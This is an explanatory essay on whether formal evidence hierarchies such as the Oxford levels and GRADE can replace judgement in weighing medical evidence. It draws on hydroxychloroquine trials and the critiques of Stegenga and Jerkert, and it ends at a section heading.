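# Can formal evidence hierarchies replace judgement in weighing different kinds of evidence?

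## What is an evidence hierarchy, and what would it mean for one to replace judgement?

An evidence hierarchy ranks kinds of study by how far people can trust their results. Doctors, guideline writers and government agencies use such rankings when many dissimilar studies of the same question disagree. The best-known hierarchies, which come from medicine, put experiments that assign treatments by chance near the top and reasoning from physiology or laboratory work near the bottom. The hope is that people can then settle conflicts by rule instead of deferring to the most senior expert. People have long disputed how much of the weighing can be done by rule.

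Hydroxychloroquine is a good example of this kind of conflict. In early 2020 doctors had no proven treatment for Covid-19, and this old malaria drug looked promising. Its close relative chloroquine acts against the virus in laboratory cultures, but only at concentrations above the free drug levels in the blood of malaria patients (Horby, Mafham and colleagues, 2020). Small animal studies had shown no benefit.

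*Treatment with hydroxychloroquine, azithromycin, and combination in patients hospitalized with COVID-19* (2020) then reported results from 2,541 patients in six Michigan hospitals. Of those who received hydroxychloroquine alone, 13.5% died in hospital, compared with 26.4% of those who received neither it nor the antibiotic azithromycin. After adjusting for risk factors, the researchers estimated a 66% reduction in the hazard of death.

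Horby and colleagues got a very different answer from RECOVERY, a trial at 176 British hospitals. They randomly assigned 1,561 patients to hydroxychloroquine and 3,155 to usual care. Within 28 days, 27.0% of the first group and 25.0% of the second had died. The ratio of the two death rates was 1.09, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) from 0.97 to 1.23. That range includes a tiny benefit and a moderate harm, but nothing close to a 66% reduction. The Michigan paper appeared in July 2020, four weeks after the RECOVERY team had made its preliminary result public, so a doctor that summer had to weigh all of these findings together.

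### The basic kinds of study

The Michigan study is a retrospective cohort study, meaning that researchers looked back at a group of people and compared what happened to those who received a treatment with what happened to those who did not. Doctors chose who got the drug, and their reasons may themselves have affected survival. Statisticians call this problem confounding, and they can adjust only for differences that somebody measured. In a commentary covered by EyeWire News, Todd Lee and colleagues pointed to the hospitals' growing experience with Covid-19 as another possible explanation of the result. Reviewers at Johns Hopkins judged the study's limitations too substantial for anyone to conclude from it whether the drug helped or harmed.

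A randomised trial assigns participants to treatment or comparison by chance, so doctors cannot steer the patients they expect to do well into one group. In the RECOVERY trial, use of other drugs was nearly even between the groups, with 9.1% of the hydroxychloroquine group and 9.2% of the usual-care group receiving the steroid dexamethasone. But chance does not guarantee balance on everything that matters, and a trial can go wrong in many other ways.

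In a case-control study, researchers work in the opposite direction from a cohort study, starting with people who already have a disease, finding similar people who do not, and looking back for differences in what the two groups took or were exposed to. In a systematic review, researchers use a stated method to search for all the studies on a question, and they appraise each one. They often add a meta-analysis, which pools the results statistically into one estimate and gives more weight to the more precise studies. *Efficacy and Safety of Hydroxychloroquine for Hospitalized COVID-19 Patients* does both for 13 randomised trials with 18,540 patients. The pooled risk of death at 30 days with hydroxychloroquine was 1.08 times that of the comparison groups, with an interval from 1.00 to 1.16. Some hierarchies put such reviews at the very top, but 11 of the 13 trials in this one raised at least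 some concern about bias.

Internal validity is freedom from systematic error in a study's result for the people studied, while external validity is how far that result holds for other people and places. RECOVERY has a strong claim to internal validity on deaths among hospital patients, but it did not test the drug on people with early symptoms at home. *Down with the Hierarchies* (Stegenga 2013) gives a starker example, the RECORD trial of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone. The trial ran in dozens of countries, yet 99% of its participants were white, and they had heart attacks at about 40% of the rate of comparable people outside it. Randomisation does not correct for such differences between participants and other patients.

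### The Oxford levels

The Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine (CEBM) drew up one of the most widely used hierarchies from 1998 onwards and updated it in 2009. For questions about treatment, it runs as follows.

| Level | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|
| 1a | Systematic review of randomised trials with broadly consistent results |
| 1b | Single randomised trial with a narrow confidence interval |
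| 1c | "All or none": all patients died before the treatment existed and some now survive, or some died before and none now do |
| 2a | Systematic review of cohort studies with broadly consistent results |
| 2b | Single cohort study, or a low-quality randomised trial |
| 2c | "Outcomes" research; ecological studies, which compare whole populations |
| 3a | Systematic review of case-control studies with broadly consistent results |
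| 3b | Single case-control study |
| 4 | Case series (reports on a run of patients, with no comparison group); poor cohort and case-control studies |
| 5 | Expert opinion without explicit appraisal, or reasoning from physiology, laboratory work or first principles |

RECOVERY is at level 1b and the pooled trials are at 1a. The Michigan study is at 2b, or at 4 if a reader thinks it handled confounding badly. The laboratory finding is at 5.

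The order depends on the question. The Oxford column for prognosis (how a disease is likely to run) ranks reviews of cohort studies that follow patients from an early stage of illness highest, since there is nothing to randomise. Harms are another exception. Stegenga points out that most serious harms of medicines are discovered only after approval, through observational reports, because researchers usually design trials to detect benefit. Jerkert (2021), in *On the Meaning of Medical Evidence Hierarchies*, notes that some hierarchies put the "n-of-1" trial, a trial on a single patient, first. That makes sense only if the question is what will help this patient rather than what helps patients on average.

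In *Hierarchies of Evidence in Evidence-Based Medicine*, Blunt (2015) traces the first hierarchy to a 1979 Canadian government task force on routine health checks. The idea spread in the early 1990s with evidence-based medicine, a movement whose founders wanted doctors to rely on studies of patients rather than on the word of senior clinicians or on biological reasons to expect a treatment to work. Hydroxychloroquine is a fair example of how relying on biological reasoning can go wrong. Hierarchies have since spread to education, criminal justice and social work, and Blunt observes in *5 years* that these fields tend to adopt the simplest versions.

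### What "higher" means

If a hierarchy places trials above cohort studies, we can infer little from that ranking, on any defensible interpretation, about a particular trial and a particular cohort study.

Jerkert separates four readings. On the strictest, "non-overlapping stronger", even the worst trial gives stronger evidence than the best cohort study. Some early teaching came close to this, with one textbook advising readers to stop reading a paper on treatment if the study was not randomised. Jerkert allows that this may be sensible for a doctor with a few minutes to spare, but finds it untenable for a panel with months to work. The quality of real trials varies too much. Stegenga cites a review of 107 trials of one intervention. For 85% of them, it was unclear whether the researchers had properly hidden upcoming treatment assignments from those enrolling patients. Meanwhile, the first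 evidence that smoking causes lung cancer came from large studies without randomisation.

On a softer reading, higher-ranked evidence is stronger, other things being equal, so a trial outweighs a cohort study that matches it in every other relevant respect. But it is hard to say what would count as a match, since trials usually have strict entry rules and cohort studies usually do not. When a trial is compared with reasoning about mechanisms, "other things being equal" hardly means anything.

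Jerkert finds the two remaining readings credible. On the "typically stronger" reading, the median trial, say, gives stronger evidence than the median cohort study. (Comparing averages would require a numerical scale of evidential strength, and there is no agreed scale.) On the "ideally stronger" reading, the best trial that researchers could carry out in practice gives stronger evidence than the best cohort study they could carry out.

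An objection to "typically stronger" may not apply to "ideally stronger". Some researchers object to ranking trials above observational studies because, they say, the two give much the same results for the same treatment. If they are right, that counts against "typically stronger", but it has little bearing on "ideally stronger" if the comparison included mediocre studies of both kinds.

Stegenga classifies the readings differently. On an "absolute" reading, all studies at the top of a hierarchy are reliable and all those at the bottom are unreliable. Stegenga knows of nobody who defends this. Most of Stegenga's arguments target the usual view, which is "relative" but "categorical": studies from higher levels are necessarily more reliable than studies from lower ones, other things being equal. Jerkert equates the absolute reading with "non-overlapping stronger", which seems slightly off,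 since Stegenga's wording is about whether a study is reliable, not whether it is more reliable than another. The categorical reading matches "stronger, other things being equal" fairly well.

Both of Jerkert's preferred readings describe whole classes of study. If the median trial scores 60 on some scale of strength and the median cohort study scores 40, trials are "typically stronger", but a cohort study that scores 70 is still stronger than a trial that scores 50. The ranking doesn't identify such pairs, so somebody has to examine the two studies.

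### Four jobs that people run together

Much of the argument about hierarchies goes astray because "weighing evidence" covers several different tasks.

An evidence hierarchy ranks types of study by how prone they are to error, before anyone has read the results. *The need for a rationalist turn in evidence‐based medicine* makes the fair point that "hierarchy of evidence" is a misnomer, because the list ranks methods rather than evidence. The ranking also rests on a prior judgement about which biases matter.

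Grading a body of evidence means saying how much trust a set of studies deserves. CEBM's 2009 document has a separate scale for this, from A to D. Consistent level 1 studies get an A, consistent level 2 or 3 studies a B, and level 4 studies a C. Level 5 evidence gets a D, and so do "troublingly inconsistent" studies of any level. GRADE, the best-known graded hierarchy in medicine, also grades bodies of evidence, but in more steps.

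Judging relevance means deciding which findings bear on the hypothesis, and how strongly. For example, someone must decide whether activity in a laboratory culture counts for anything once there are data on deaths, or whether a trial in hospital patients counts for people at home. The Oxford scale lowers the grade for "extrapolations", where the new situation differs from the original study in ways that could matter clinically, but it has no test for when a difference is large enough to matter. Philosophers call the lack of an agreed criterion for such decisions a relevance problem.

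Combining findings into one verdict is the job people most often expect a hierarchy to do, and the one it is least suited to. Stegenga and Jerkert agree on this, though they disagree on much else. Stegenga says that in practice users ignore the lower levels. That works well enough for hydroxychloroquine, because RECOVERY was large and the pooled trials point the same way. It works badly when the trial is small and flawed and the cohort study is large and careful. If the top-level studies conflict, the Oxford scale gives a grade of D, which records the conflict without resolving it.

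Deciding whether to treat is a further step. In the introduction to its simpler 2011 levels, CEBM tells readers to also ask whether their patient resembles those studied, whether the benefit outweighs the harms, whether another treatment would be better, and what the patient wants.

### Three claims about replacement

Judgement, in this debate, is best understood as a decision about evidence that the stated rules leave open, so that competent people who follow them can still differ. This suggests a rough test. Give two competent teams the same rules and the same studies, and see where they part ways. (Agreement is not enough by itself. A rule to believe whichever study is oldest would produce perfect agreement and terrible medicine.)

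Full replacement is the claim that rules can do all four jobs. Two teams applying those rules to the same evidence would always reach the same verdict, and it would be a good one. Critics tend to have this claim in mind. Rawlins (2008), who then chaired the British agency that decides which treatments the health service should fund, complained in *Statistics can help, but doctors must also use their judgement* that hierarchies "attempt to replace judgement" with an oversimple assessment of quality.

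Few defenders claim that much, but some people still aim for it. The European Union now runs joint assessments of new health technologies, and Toumi, Falissard and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemological Tensions in the EU HTA Joint Clinical Assessment*, describe a design meant to be factual and free of value judgements, which they think is impossible. The law forbids assessors to rank outcomes, so on their account a very rare, mild side effect must get the same attention as death. Even this design does not fully replace judgement. The assessors cannot make recommendations, and Toumi and colleagues find it unclear how certainty about many separate outcomes will add up to certainty about the treatment.

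Partial replacement is the claim that rules can do some of the jobs and leave the rest to people. CEBM's 2011 levels fit this claim, because CEBM presents them as a short-cut for finding the likely best evidence quickly. In its example, a search on atrial fibrillation and the drug warfarin returned 2,175 articles, and a filter for randomised trials reduced these to seven. A doctor who starts with those seven has let a rule decide where to look, but still has to decide what to believe. CEBM insists on "a healthy dose of judgement and thought", but concedes in the background paper to the levels that hierarchies of every kind encourage people to stop using judgement. Careless users may therefore treat the levels as a full replacement, even though CEBM offers them as a partial one.

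The most modest claim is that rules only make judgement explicit. People still do all four jobs, but they must record each decision and give a reason for it under a set heading. If two teams graded the Michigan study differently, one as a sound cohort study and the other as a poor one, a reader could see that they disagreed about confounding and check that point. This claim can be true even if every rule leaves room for disagreement, but it fails if the recorded reasons are not the panel's actual reasons.

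## How does a graded hierarchy such as GRADE reach its rating?

GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is a procedure for rating how certain people can be about a treatment's effects. Review teams apply it to a whole body of evidence, one outcome at a time, so the evidence on deaths may get a higher rating than the evidence on pain. The type of study sets the starting level, which the team can lower for any of five reasons and sometimes raise. The final rating is high, moderate, low or very low. Cochrane, a large publisher of systematic reviews, has adopted the approach.

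By 2025 the GRADE instructions were spread across many articles, so Gordon Guyatt of McMaster University and many co-authors published Core GRADE, a shorter version in seven *BMJ* papers. *Core GRADE 1* (Guyatt and colleagues, 2025) describes the series as covering the "core judgments" that reviewers need to make. Some steps use fixed numbers, but nearly every step involves a judgment that two competent teams could make differently.

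### Framing the question

Reviewers begin by filling in four headings that GRADE supplies: the patients, the treatment, the alternative they will compare it with, and the outcome. According to MAGICapp's *What is and how to make a PICO question*, a help page for guideline software, the most challenging decision at this stage is how broadly to define the patient group and the treatment.

In *Core GRADE 3*, Guyatt, Schandelmaier and colleagues (2025) recommend broad definitions because the relative effect of a treatment (say, a cut of one fifth in deaths) seldom differs between old and young patients or between sicker and healthier ones. They advise reviewers who are confident that it differs to ask two questions. Reviewers who only suspect a difference should state beforehand which group they expect to benefit more, then pool all the patients and test the suspicion. One team, reviewing when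 to start HIV drugs in patients who also have tuberculosis, predicted that early treatment would do worse in patients with few CD4 immune cells. The results leaned the other way, though chance could easily explain the difference. Without that prediction, the team might have presented the difference as a discovery.

### The starting level

GRADE starts evidence from randomised trials at high certainty and evidence from non-randomised studies at low. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025) justify the difference in *Core GRADE 4* by the confounding that can remain after statistical adjustment. This step comes closest to a pure rule, because a rater needs to know only the study's design. RECOVERY would start at high and the Michigan hydroxychloroquine study at low.

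Versions of GRADE differ even on where each study design starts. NHMRC's *Assessing certainty of evidence*, guidance from Australia's national medical research council, starts non-randomised trials at high, like randomised ones, and only observational studies at low. Core GRADE also makes an exception for harms that only treated people can suffer. A study of more than 97,000 outpatient colonoscopies found a perforated bowel in 0.85 per 1,000 patients. Hardly anyone's bowel perforates spontaneously in a given month, so Guyatt and colleagues count this as high-certainty evidence although the study had no comparison group. Raters have to recognise which harms qualify for this exception.

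### Risk of bias and publication bias

Reviewers check each study against a list of items, such as whether the people who assessed the outcomes knew who had received the treatment. They then label the study as having a low or high risk of bias. Guyatt and colleagues admit that there is "no definitive way" to decide how many bad items make a study high risk. In three reviews they describe, the thresholds were one bad item, two out of seven, and three out of eight. They consider a threshold of one or two reasonable and anything higher questionable. On how often a risk of bias leads to actual bias, they write, "We do not know the answer and are unlikely ever to know."

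The next step is more mechanical. If the high-risk studies carry most of the weight in the pooled result (the suggested cut-offs are 55% and 65%), reviewers normally lower the rating by one level. If the low-risk studies carry a substantial share of the weight, reviewers compare the two sets of results. In a review of corticosteroids for pneumonia, the low-risk trials found that the drugs shortened hospital stays by 1.0 day, and the high-risk trials found 4.4 days. The reviewers relied on the low-risk trials alone and did not lower the rating. When the two sets agree, reviewers pool all the studies and leave the rating unchanged, reasoning that the flaws had little effect on the results.

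This comparison is one of the better ideas in GRADE because it uses data to test a concern about bias. But it still depends on the earlier choice of which studies to label high-risk. A strict team will label more studies high-risk than a lenient one, so the two can apply the same 55% cut-off to the same trials and get different ratings.

Publication bias arises when studies with disappointing results go unpublished. Of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration, the agency considered 38 positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the 36 negative or doubtful trials, 22 were not published and 11 were published as though they were positive. Reviewers seldom have records that good, so they look for a suspicious shortage of small, unfavourable studies. They also worry when all the available studies are small and companies paid for most of them. Guyatt and colleagues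 describe the exercise as "guessing at the presence of something that one cannot document" and allow only two verdicts, "undetected" and "strongly suspected".

### Imprecision, with a worked rating

A result is imprecise if its confidence interval is too wide to support the claim that reviewers want to make, so the rating depends on the claim. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) offers two options. Reviewers can rate their certainty that the treatment has any effect, using zero as the threshold. Alternatively, they can rate their certainty that the effect is big enough to matter, using the minimal important difference, which is the smallest change that patients would regard as important. If the interval crosses the chosen threshold, reviewers lower the rating by one level.

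In an invented example, several pooled randomised trials of a drug give a risk ratio for death of 0.80 (95% interval 0.66 to 0.97). Without the drug, 10% of patients die. Multiplying 10% by the risk ratio gives 8.0% with the drug (6.6% to 9.7%), so the drug prevents 2.0 deaths per 100 patients (0.3 to 3.4). The raters have no other concerns about the trials.

If the target is "any effect", the rating stays at high because the interval lies entirely above zero. If the raters instead decide that a reduction matters only if it is at least 1 death per 100, the interval from the same data includes reductions too small to matter, and the rating drops to moderate.

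The rating also depends on the patients' starting risk, because the threshold is a number of deaths rather than a proportion. The table applies the same risk ratio to three groups, with wording adapted from Core GRADE's standard phrases.

| Deaths without the drug | Threshold | Deaths prevented per 100 (95% interval) | Rating | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Zero | 2.0 (0.3 to 3.4) | High | The drug reduces deaths |
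| 10% | 1 per 100 | 2.0 (0.3 to 3.4) | Moderate | The drug likely has an important benefit |
| 40% | 1 per 100 | 8.0 (1.2 to 13.6) | High | The drug has an important benefit |
| 4% | 1 per 100 | 0.8 (0.1 to 1.4) | Moderate | The drug likely has little to no benefit |

A rating can reasonably depend on the threshold reviewers choose. "The drug prevents at least one death per hundred" is a stronger claim than "the drug prevents some deaths", so the same data should leave people less sure of it. But trial data can't establish how small a benefit is worth having, because that depends on what patients value. Reviewers face this choice in practice. In pooled trials, corticosteroids for pneumonia prevented 29 deaths per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 6 to 52. Guyatt and colleagues point out that reviewers would lower the rating by one level if they set the smallest important difference at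 10 deaths per 1,000, but not if they set it at 5. Using zero as the threshold usually avoids the question, but if the best estimate is close to zero, reviewers still have to decide how small an effect counts as "little to no" effect.

Reviewers can lower a rating by two levels when the confidence interval is very wide. In a review of lower steroid doses for vasculitis (inflammation of the blood vessels), the best estimate was 21 fewer deaths per 1,000, but the interval ran from 60 fewer to 36 more. Guyatt and colleagues would lower the rating by two levels, partly because the interval includes both an important benefit and an important harm. They also suggest that reviewers consider which wording they would want to publish. Lowering the rating by one level leads to "likely results in" an important reduction, and lowering it by two leads to "may result in" one, so reviewers who prefer "may"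 should lower it by two. This advice is practical, but it means reviewers choose the conclusion first and then the rating that fits it.

GRADE also advises reviewers to consider lowering the rating by one level when trials suggest a relative reduction of more than 40%, or possibly 30%, because later research often fails to confirm early reports of very large effects. This applies even if the confidence interval crosses no decision threshold, unless the trials together have as many participants as one properly planned trial would need.

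### Inconsistency

Trials of the same treatment may give inconsistent results. Reviewers use a plot of the results to judge how far apart the estimates are, how much their confidence intervals overlap, and which side of the threshold they fall on. If the results are badly inconsistent and no explanation stated in advance accounts for this, they lower the rating by one level.

Guyatt and colleagues illustrate this with 13 trials of painkilling injections around the joint after knee replacement. About 95% of the variation between the trials was due to something other than chance, as measured by I², a standard statistic. Yet 12 of the 13 trials favoured the injections, so a team asking whether they work at all would not lower the rating. A team asking whether they reduce pain by at least 10 points on a 100-point scale would lower it by one level, because five trials found a smaller reduction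 and eight found one at least that large. Guyatt and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers want "hard and fast rules" for I², but say that its limitations make such rules problematic. They say only that serious inconsistency is rare when I² is below 30%.

### Indirectness

A GRADE team deals with relevance by assessing indirectness, meaning a mismatch between the question the studies addressed and the one the team is asking. Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 5*, tell raters to compare the studies with the target question under each of the four headings. For each substantial difference, raters "must judge the likelihood that magnitude of effects will differ substantially". The more likely this is, the stronger the case for lowering the rating by one level, or occasionally two.

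Core GRADE supplies some rough expectations, drawn from experience with past trials.

| Mismatch | Example | Likelihood of lowering the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Trials in adults, question about children | Low |
| Treatment | Many participants stopped taking the drug | Intermediate |
| Comparison | A new drug tested against placebo when an effective drug exists | Substantial |
| Outcome | Trials measured bone density, patients care about fractures | High |

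These expectations do not settle individual cases, although a team that ignored them would probably do worse. For example, trials in 2020 and 2021 found that certain antibody treatments for Covid-19 reduced deaths, and the World Health Organization recommended them. Then the omicron variant spread, and laboratory tests showed that the antibodies neutralised it much less well. Nobody had run a trial of them against omicron, but the guideline panel decided that the old trials were now only very indirect evidence, and strongly recommended against the antibodies. The panel gave more weight to laboratory work, which sits at the bottom of the Oxford levels, than to randomised trials.

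Guyatt and colleagues endorse this decision but call the early enthusiasm for hydroxychloroquine misguided, although both drew on laboratory results. These two positions are probably consistent. The antibodies work by attaching to the virus's spike protein and neutralising the virus, so if they no longer neutralise it, a necessary step in the treatment has failed. Stopping a virus in a dish, by contrast, is not sufficient to help a patient. That reasoning seems right, but it depends on knowing how the treatments work. GRADE gives the panel a heading under which to record the argument, but no test of whether the argument is good. Guyatt and colleagues describe such reasoning about mechanisms as less secure than direct evidence.

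The same trial can be direct evidence for one reader and indirect for another. Researchers in Norway, Poland and Sweden allocated more than 84,000 people to receive or not receive an invitation to colonoscopy screening. The invitation reduced the relative risk of bowel cancer by 18%, or about 2 cases per 1,000 people over ten years, but in Poland only a third of those invited took part. For a health ministry deciding whether to send invitations, this is direct evidence. A person deciding whether to go needs to know the effect of the examination itself, which the trial understates. An analysis of the Norwegian data estimated that people who attended would cut their risk by 45%, or about 6 cases per 1,000. This estimate is more direct evidence for that person, but it has a higher risk of bias, and GRADE has no formula for weighing indirectness against risk of bias.

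The main difficulty with outcomes is the use of surrogates, which are measurements that stand in for something patients care about. Some early trials of treatments for bone and heart complications of kidney failure measured calcium and phosphate metabolism. Guyatt and colleagues would lower the rating by two levels if these trials were used as evidence about fractures, but perhaps by only one if the trials had measured bone density. They write that the size of the reduction "depends on one's understanding of the likelihood" that a change in the patient's health will follow a change in the surrogate. Reviewers could instead model that link numerically, but Guyatt and colleagues leave this out of Core GRADE because they expect it to add little rigour.

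Indirect evidence can also be rated higher than direct evidence. One team asked whether dialysis patients bleed more with mechanical heart valves than with valves made from animal tissue. Observational studies of these patients gave only very low certainty. But people with mechanical valves need long-term anti-clotting drugs such as warfarin, so the team turned to five randomised trials of warfarin in other kinds of patients. Bleeding was about three times as frequent with warfarin as with placebo. The team lowered the rating by one level because the patients differed, and reported moderate certainty that mechanical valves increase bleeding. The reviewers had to make the link from warfarin to valves themselves, because a ranking of study types does not show which indirect evidence is relevant.

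Panels often rely on indirect evidence without saying so, and giving it a heading at least makes that harder to do. Guyatt and colleagues cite a study of guideline recommendations labelled "expert opinion", which found that most of them rested on indirect evidence.

### Rating up

Non-randomised evidence can rise from a low rating if the studies are well conducted and the effect is large. Guyatt and colleagues suggest considering a rise of one level for a risk ratio above 2 or below 0.5, and two levels for a ratio above 5 or below 0.2. For example, infants who slept on their fronts had 4.46 times the odds of sudden infant death of those who slept on their backs, which would raise the rating by one level. Modelling suggests that confounding seldom produces effects beyond these thresholds.

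The thresholds are precise, but raters apply them only after deciding that the studies are sound. The Michigan study's 66% reduction in the hazard of death is a hazard ratio of 0.34, well inside the range for one extra level. A rater who thought that the researchers had dealt adequately with confounding could have raised this evidence from low to moderate, provided that the confidence interval was narrow enough, while a more sceptical rater would have lowered it to very low. This single judgement could therefore change the rating by two levels. The results of RECOVERY suggest that the sceptical rater would have been right.

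Raters can also raise the rating if larger doses go with larger effects. Here too they need to know something about the subject. For example, several studies found more pancreatic cancer in people who drank more coffee, but smoking turned out to be responsible, because heavier smokers also drank more coffee.

### The final level

Some teams treat the rating roughly as a sum, subtracting the levels lost and adding any gained, although GRADE involves more than that. *Pulmonary Telerehabilitation in COPD Patients*, a review of remote exercise programmes for people with lung disease, defines high certainty as all five domains satisfied, moderate as four, low as three and very low as two. Under that rule, a very wide confidence interval lowers the rating no more than a slightly wide one. *Dietary Patterns Associated With Anti-inflammatory Effects* used an algorithm that totals the downgrades,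 aiming to assess the evidence objectively. Other teams rely on judgement. *Developing an approach for assigning GRADE levels in a systematic overview* describes how a group reviewing diagnostic tests considered a scoring system and concrete rules but chose an "overall global judgement" instead.

CLARITY Research's *Core GRADE Frequently Asked Questions* favours judgement more strongly than the published Core GRADE steps suggest. In it, a reviewer asks about an outcome measured in a single trial with very few events, for which the steps seemed to give too high a rating. According to the reply, if intuition puts the certainty lower than the GRADE rating, the reviewer has applied GRADE wrongly, because ratings should reflect the raters' "educated, thoughtful gestalts", meaning their overall impressions. The reply then explains how to reach a lower rating. The trial is far too small for such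 a large effect, which takes off two levels. If the reviewer feels that "very low" is correct, they might take off three levels for imprecision instead, or look again at risk of bias and publication bias.

Another reader asks about two large trials with a risk ratio for death of 0.88 and an interval from 0.75 to 1.13. The interval includes 1, meaning no effect, so the evidence must lose at least one level for imprecision. CLARITY Research leans towards two, but advises taking off only one if the evidence has already lost a level for something else and the raters feel that "low" describes it better overall than "very low".

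There is a reasonable case for adjusting the rating after a final look at the whole, since simple subtraction can exaggerate the problems with the evidence, for instance when two borderline concerns each lower the rating by a full level. But the entry under "imprecision" then depends on things other than imprecision. Someone reading the table cannot tell whether a recorded downgrade led the raters to their verdict or they added it afterwards to fit a verdict they had already reached.

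### Stegenga's case for abandoning hierarchies

Stegenga would drop hierarchies altogether, including GRADE. The first argument is that the case for ranking ideal randomised trials first doesn't justify ranking actual trials first. In an ideal trial, the two groups are alike in every cause of the outcome except the treatment, so a difference in results logically implies that the treatment caused it. Actual trials only approximate this. Stegenga cites a survey of 127 trials in which only 15% reported how the researchers had carried out the randomisation.

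Stegenga's main example is RECORD, a trial of rosiglitazone in healthy and almost entirely white participants. GlaxoSmithKline, which made the drug, began the trial after smaller ones had suggested that rosiglitazone caused heart disease and death. The main outcome combined all deaths and hospital admissions from cardiovascular causes. Stegenga argues that many of these events probably had nothing to do with the drug and so hid its effect. Suppose, for example, that a drug doubles the rate of one kind of heart problem from 1% to 2%, while 14% of patients in each group go to hospital for unrelated cardiovascular reasons. The combined rates are 15% and 16%, so a doubling of risk appears as a relative increase of about 7%. Hospital admissions also depend on local customs and costs, which added noise in a trial that ran in dozens of countries.

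This is a strong argument against ranking trials first without assessing them further. It is weaker against GRADE, because raters can lower a trial's rating. If they noticed the diluted outcome, they could count it as indirectness. But Core GRADE and Stegenga seem to disagree about the participants. Stegenga treats their health and ethnicity as serious flaws, while Guyatt and colleagues would normally expect the relative effect to carry over to other patients and would not lower the rating. Which view is right depends on facts about the drug.

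Stegenga also objects that hierarchies discard information. A rank shows that one body of evidence is better than another but not by how much. Given the invented trials above, for example, the drug has roughly a 97% chance of preventing at least 0.4 deaths per 100 patients, an 88% chance of preventing at least 1, and a 55% chance of preventing at least 1.9, assuming a normal curve for the logarithm of the risk ratio and no prior leaning either way. A team that lowered the rating by one level for each claim would call all three "moderate".

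Stegenga points to quality assessment tools as an alternative design. These tools score a study on many features before anyone assigns it a rank. One has 24 questions, and others cover up to 35 features. Their designers can give each feature whatever weight they can justify, whereas in GRADE the study type sets the starting level and every other feature moves it by a level or two. But someone still has to choose the weights, and Stegenga warns against overestimating the rigour of these tools. A GRADE table also lists the reasons for each downgrade, which a total score alone would not show. Researchers have tested whether such scores work better in practice.

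Stegenga's point that hierarchies cannot combine findings also applies to GRADE. Guyatt and colleagues tell reviewers to turn to non-randomised studies when trials are missing or provide only low- or very-low-certainty evidence. This rule covers which evidence to use, but not how to combine a moderate body of trials with a large cohort study that contradicts them. In the omicron and heart-valve cases, reviewers combined different kinds of evidence by argument.

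### Has GRADE already given up the hierarchy?

Stegenga's most distinctive objection is that GRADE's adjustments abandon the idea they were meant to save, that of a hierarchy of methods. A traditional hierarchy ranks methods by one property, usually randomisation. Once raters also consider bias, precision, directness and size of effect, they can rate an observational study above a trial, and the ranking of methods no longer explains the result.

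Stegenga makes the same criticism of Jeremy Howick, whose 2011 book *The Philosophy of Evidence-Based Medicine* Stegenga considers the most sustained defence of hierarchies. According to Stegenga, Howick thinks that ranking is a good strategy in most cases but faces a paradox, because doctors are rightly confident in some treatments that nobody has tested in a trial. Howick's solution is to weigh together all evidence of high enough quality, including reasoning about mechanisms if the known mechanism is "not incomplete". Stegenga replies that what counts as high quality is exactly what people disagree about, that Howick does not explain how to weigh the evidence, and that the hard cases are those in which good evidence of different kinds conflicts.

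Howick is right that a default can be worth having even if it has exceptions. GRADE handles many of the paradoxical cases sensibly. For example, raters can trust the effects of insulin for diabetic ketoacidosis and adrenaline for anaphylactic shock without trials, because those effects are so rapid and dramatic. But Stegenga is right that the phrase "weigh together" describes the task and not how to do it.

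Study type still counts for a great deal in GRADE, but as a presumption that other evidence can overturn. Trials reach "high" by avoiding serious problems, while observational studies normally need both sound methods and a very large effect, such as a fivefold difference in risk. Stegenga's complaint that GRADE still depends on the categorical ranking for its starting levels is therefore close to the truth. His claim that GRADE has abandoned the hierarchy goes too far and is hard to reconcile with that complaint.

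GRADE's developers do not present it as a substitute for judgement. *GRADE guidelines 1* calls it "much more than a rating system" and describes a "transparent and structured process". Brignardello-Petersen and Guyatt (2024), in *Assessing the certainty of the evidence in systematic reviews*, call it a framework for explicitly considering the limitations of evidence. Much of Stegenga's criticism does not apply to a procedure with that aim, because a team can structure its judgements without a formula for combining them.

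The advice to fit the domains to an overall impression is more damaging, because it threatens the transparency that GRADE's developers offer in place of a formula. A fairly simple remedy would be for raters to record their judgement on each domain before they look at the total, and then note any change they make to the total and why. Readers could then check how often raters changed the total to fit their overall impression.

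## What is the relevance problem, and how much does it rule out?

A panel using GRADE can record why it gave laboratory results more weight than trials, as the panel on Covid-19 antibodies did, but GRADE provides no test of whether that decision was right. Stegenga (2009) argues in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance* that this relevance problem occurs throughout science.

Stegenga was criticising a popular idea called robustness. A hypothesis is robust if several methods that rest on independent assumptions all support it. The standard example is the case for the existence of molecules. Experiments on Brownian motion, X-ray diffraction, electrochemistry and other phenomena all gave the same value for Avogadro's number, the number of particles in a fixed amount of a substance. Stegenga accepts that such agreement is usually impressive, though it can mislead. For example, several ways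 of preparing samples for the electron microscope once agreed on a structure that biologists now regard as a by-product of the preparation. Stegenga's main complaint is that agreement is uncommon and people most need guidance when it is missing.

### The argument in five steps

1. Methods often conflict. When several kinds of study bear on one hypothesis, their results usually disagree, which Stegenga calls discordance.
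2. The conflict takes one of two forms. In inconsistency, one method supports the hypothesis and another supports its denial. In incongruity, the results come in such different terms that nobody can tell whether they conflict without making further assumptions.
3. To resolve the conflict, scientists have to choose which evidence is most relevant to the hypothesis.
4. No universal criterion for that choice is available. Some disciplines have criteria for the quality of evidence, but high-quality evidence may have little bearing on the question.
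5. So an appeal to relevance only turns a dispute about the hypothesis into a dispute about relevance.

Incongruity is the less familiar of the two forms. Suppose that a chemical makes cells in a dish divide faster, that mice fed large amounts of it develop liver tumours, and that factory workers who handle it have ordinary cancer rates. These findings don't contradict each other, but to compare them, a toxicologist must assume something about how a mouse's dose corresponds to a worker's, and about whether faster division leads to cancer. If those assumptions are implausible, the mice and the cells add nothing to the evidence about people. Stegenga points out that this is awkward for robustness, because agreement between methods is impressive only if their assumptions are independent, and the more independent the assumptions are, the harder it is to compare the results.

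The first step is the claim that discordance is the normal state of science. Stegenga supports it with one illustrative case and the remark that philosophers tend to study the history of successes, which is thin support for a claim about what usually happens. But the argument only needs discordance to be common where people want rules, and guideline panels rarely meet to discuss questions on which all the studies agree.

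### Clinchers and vouchers

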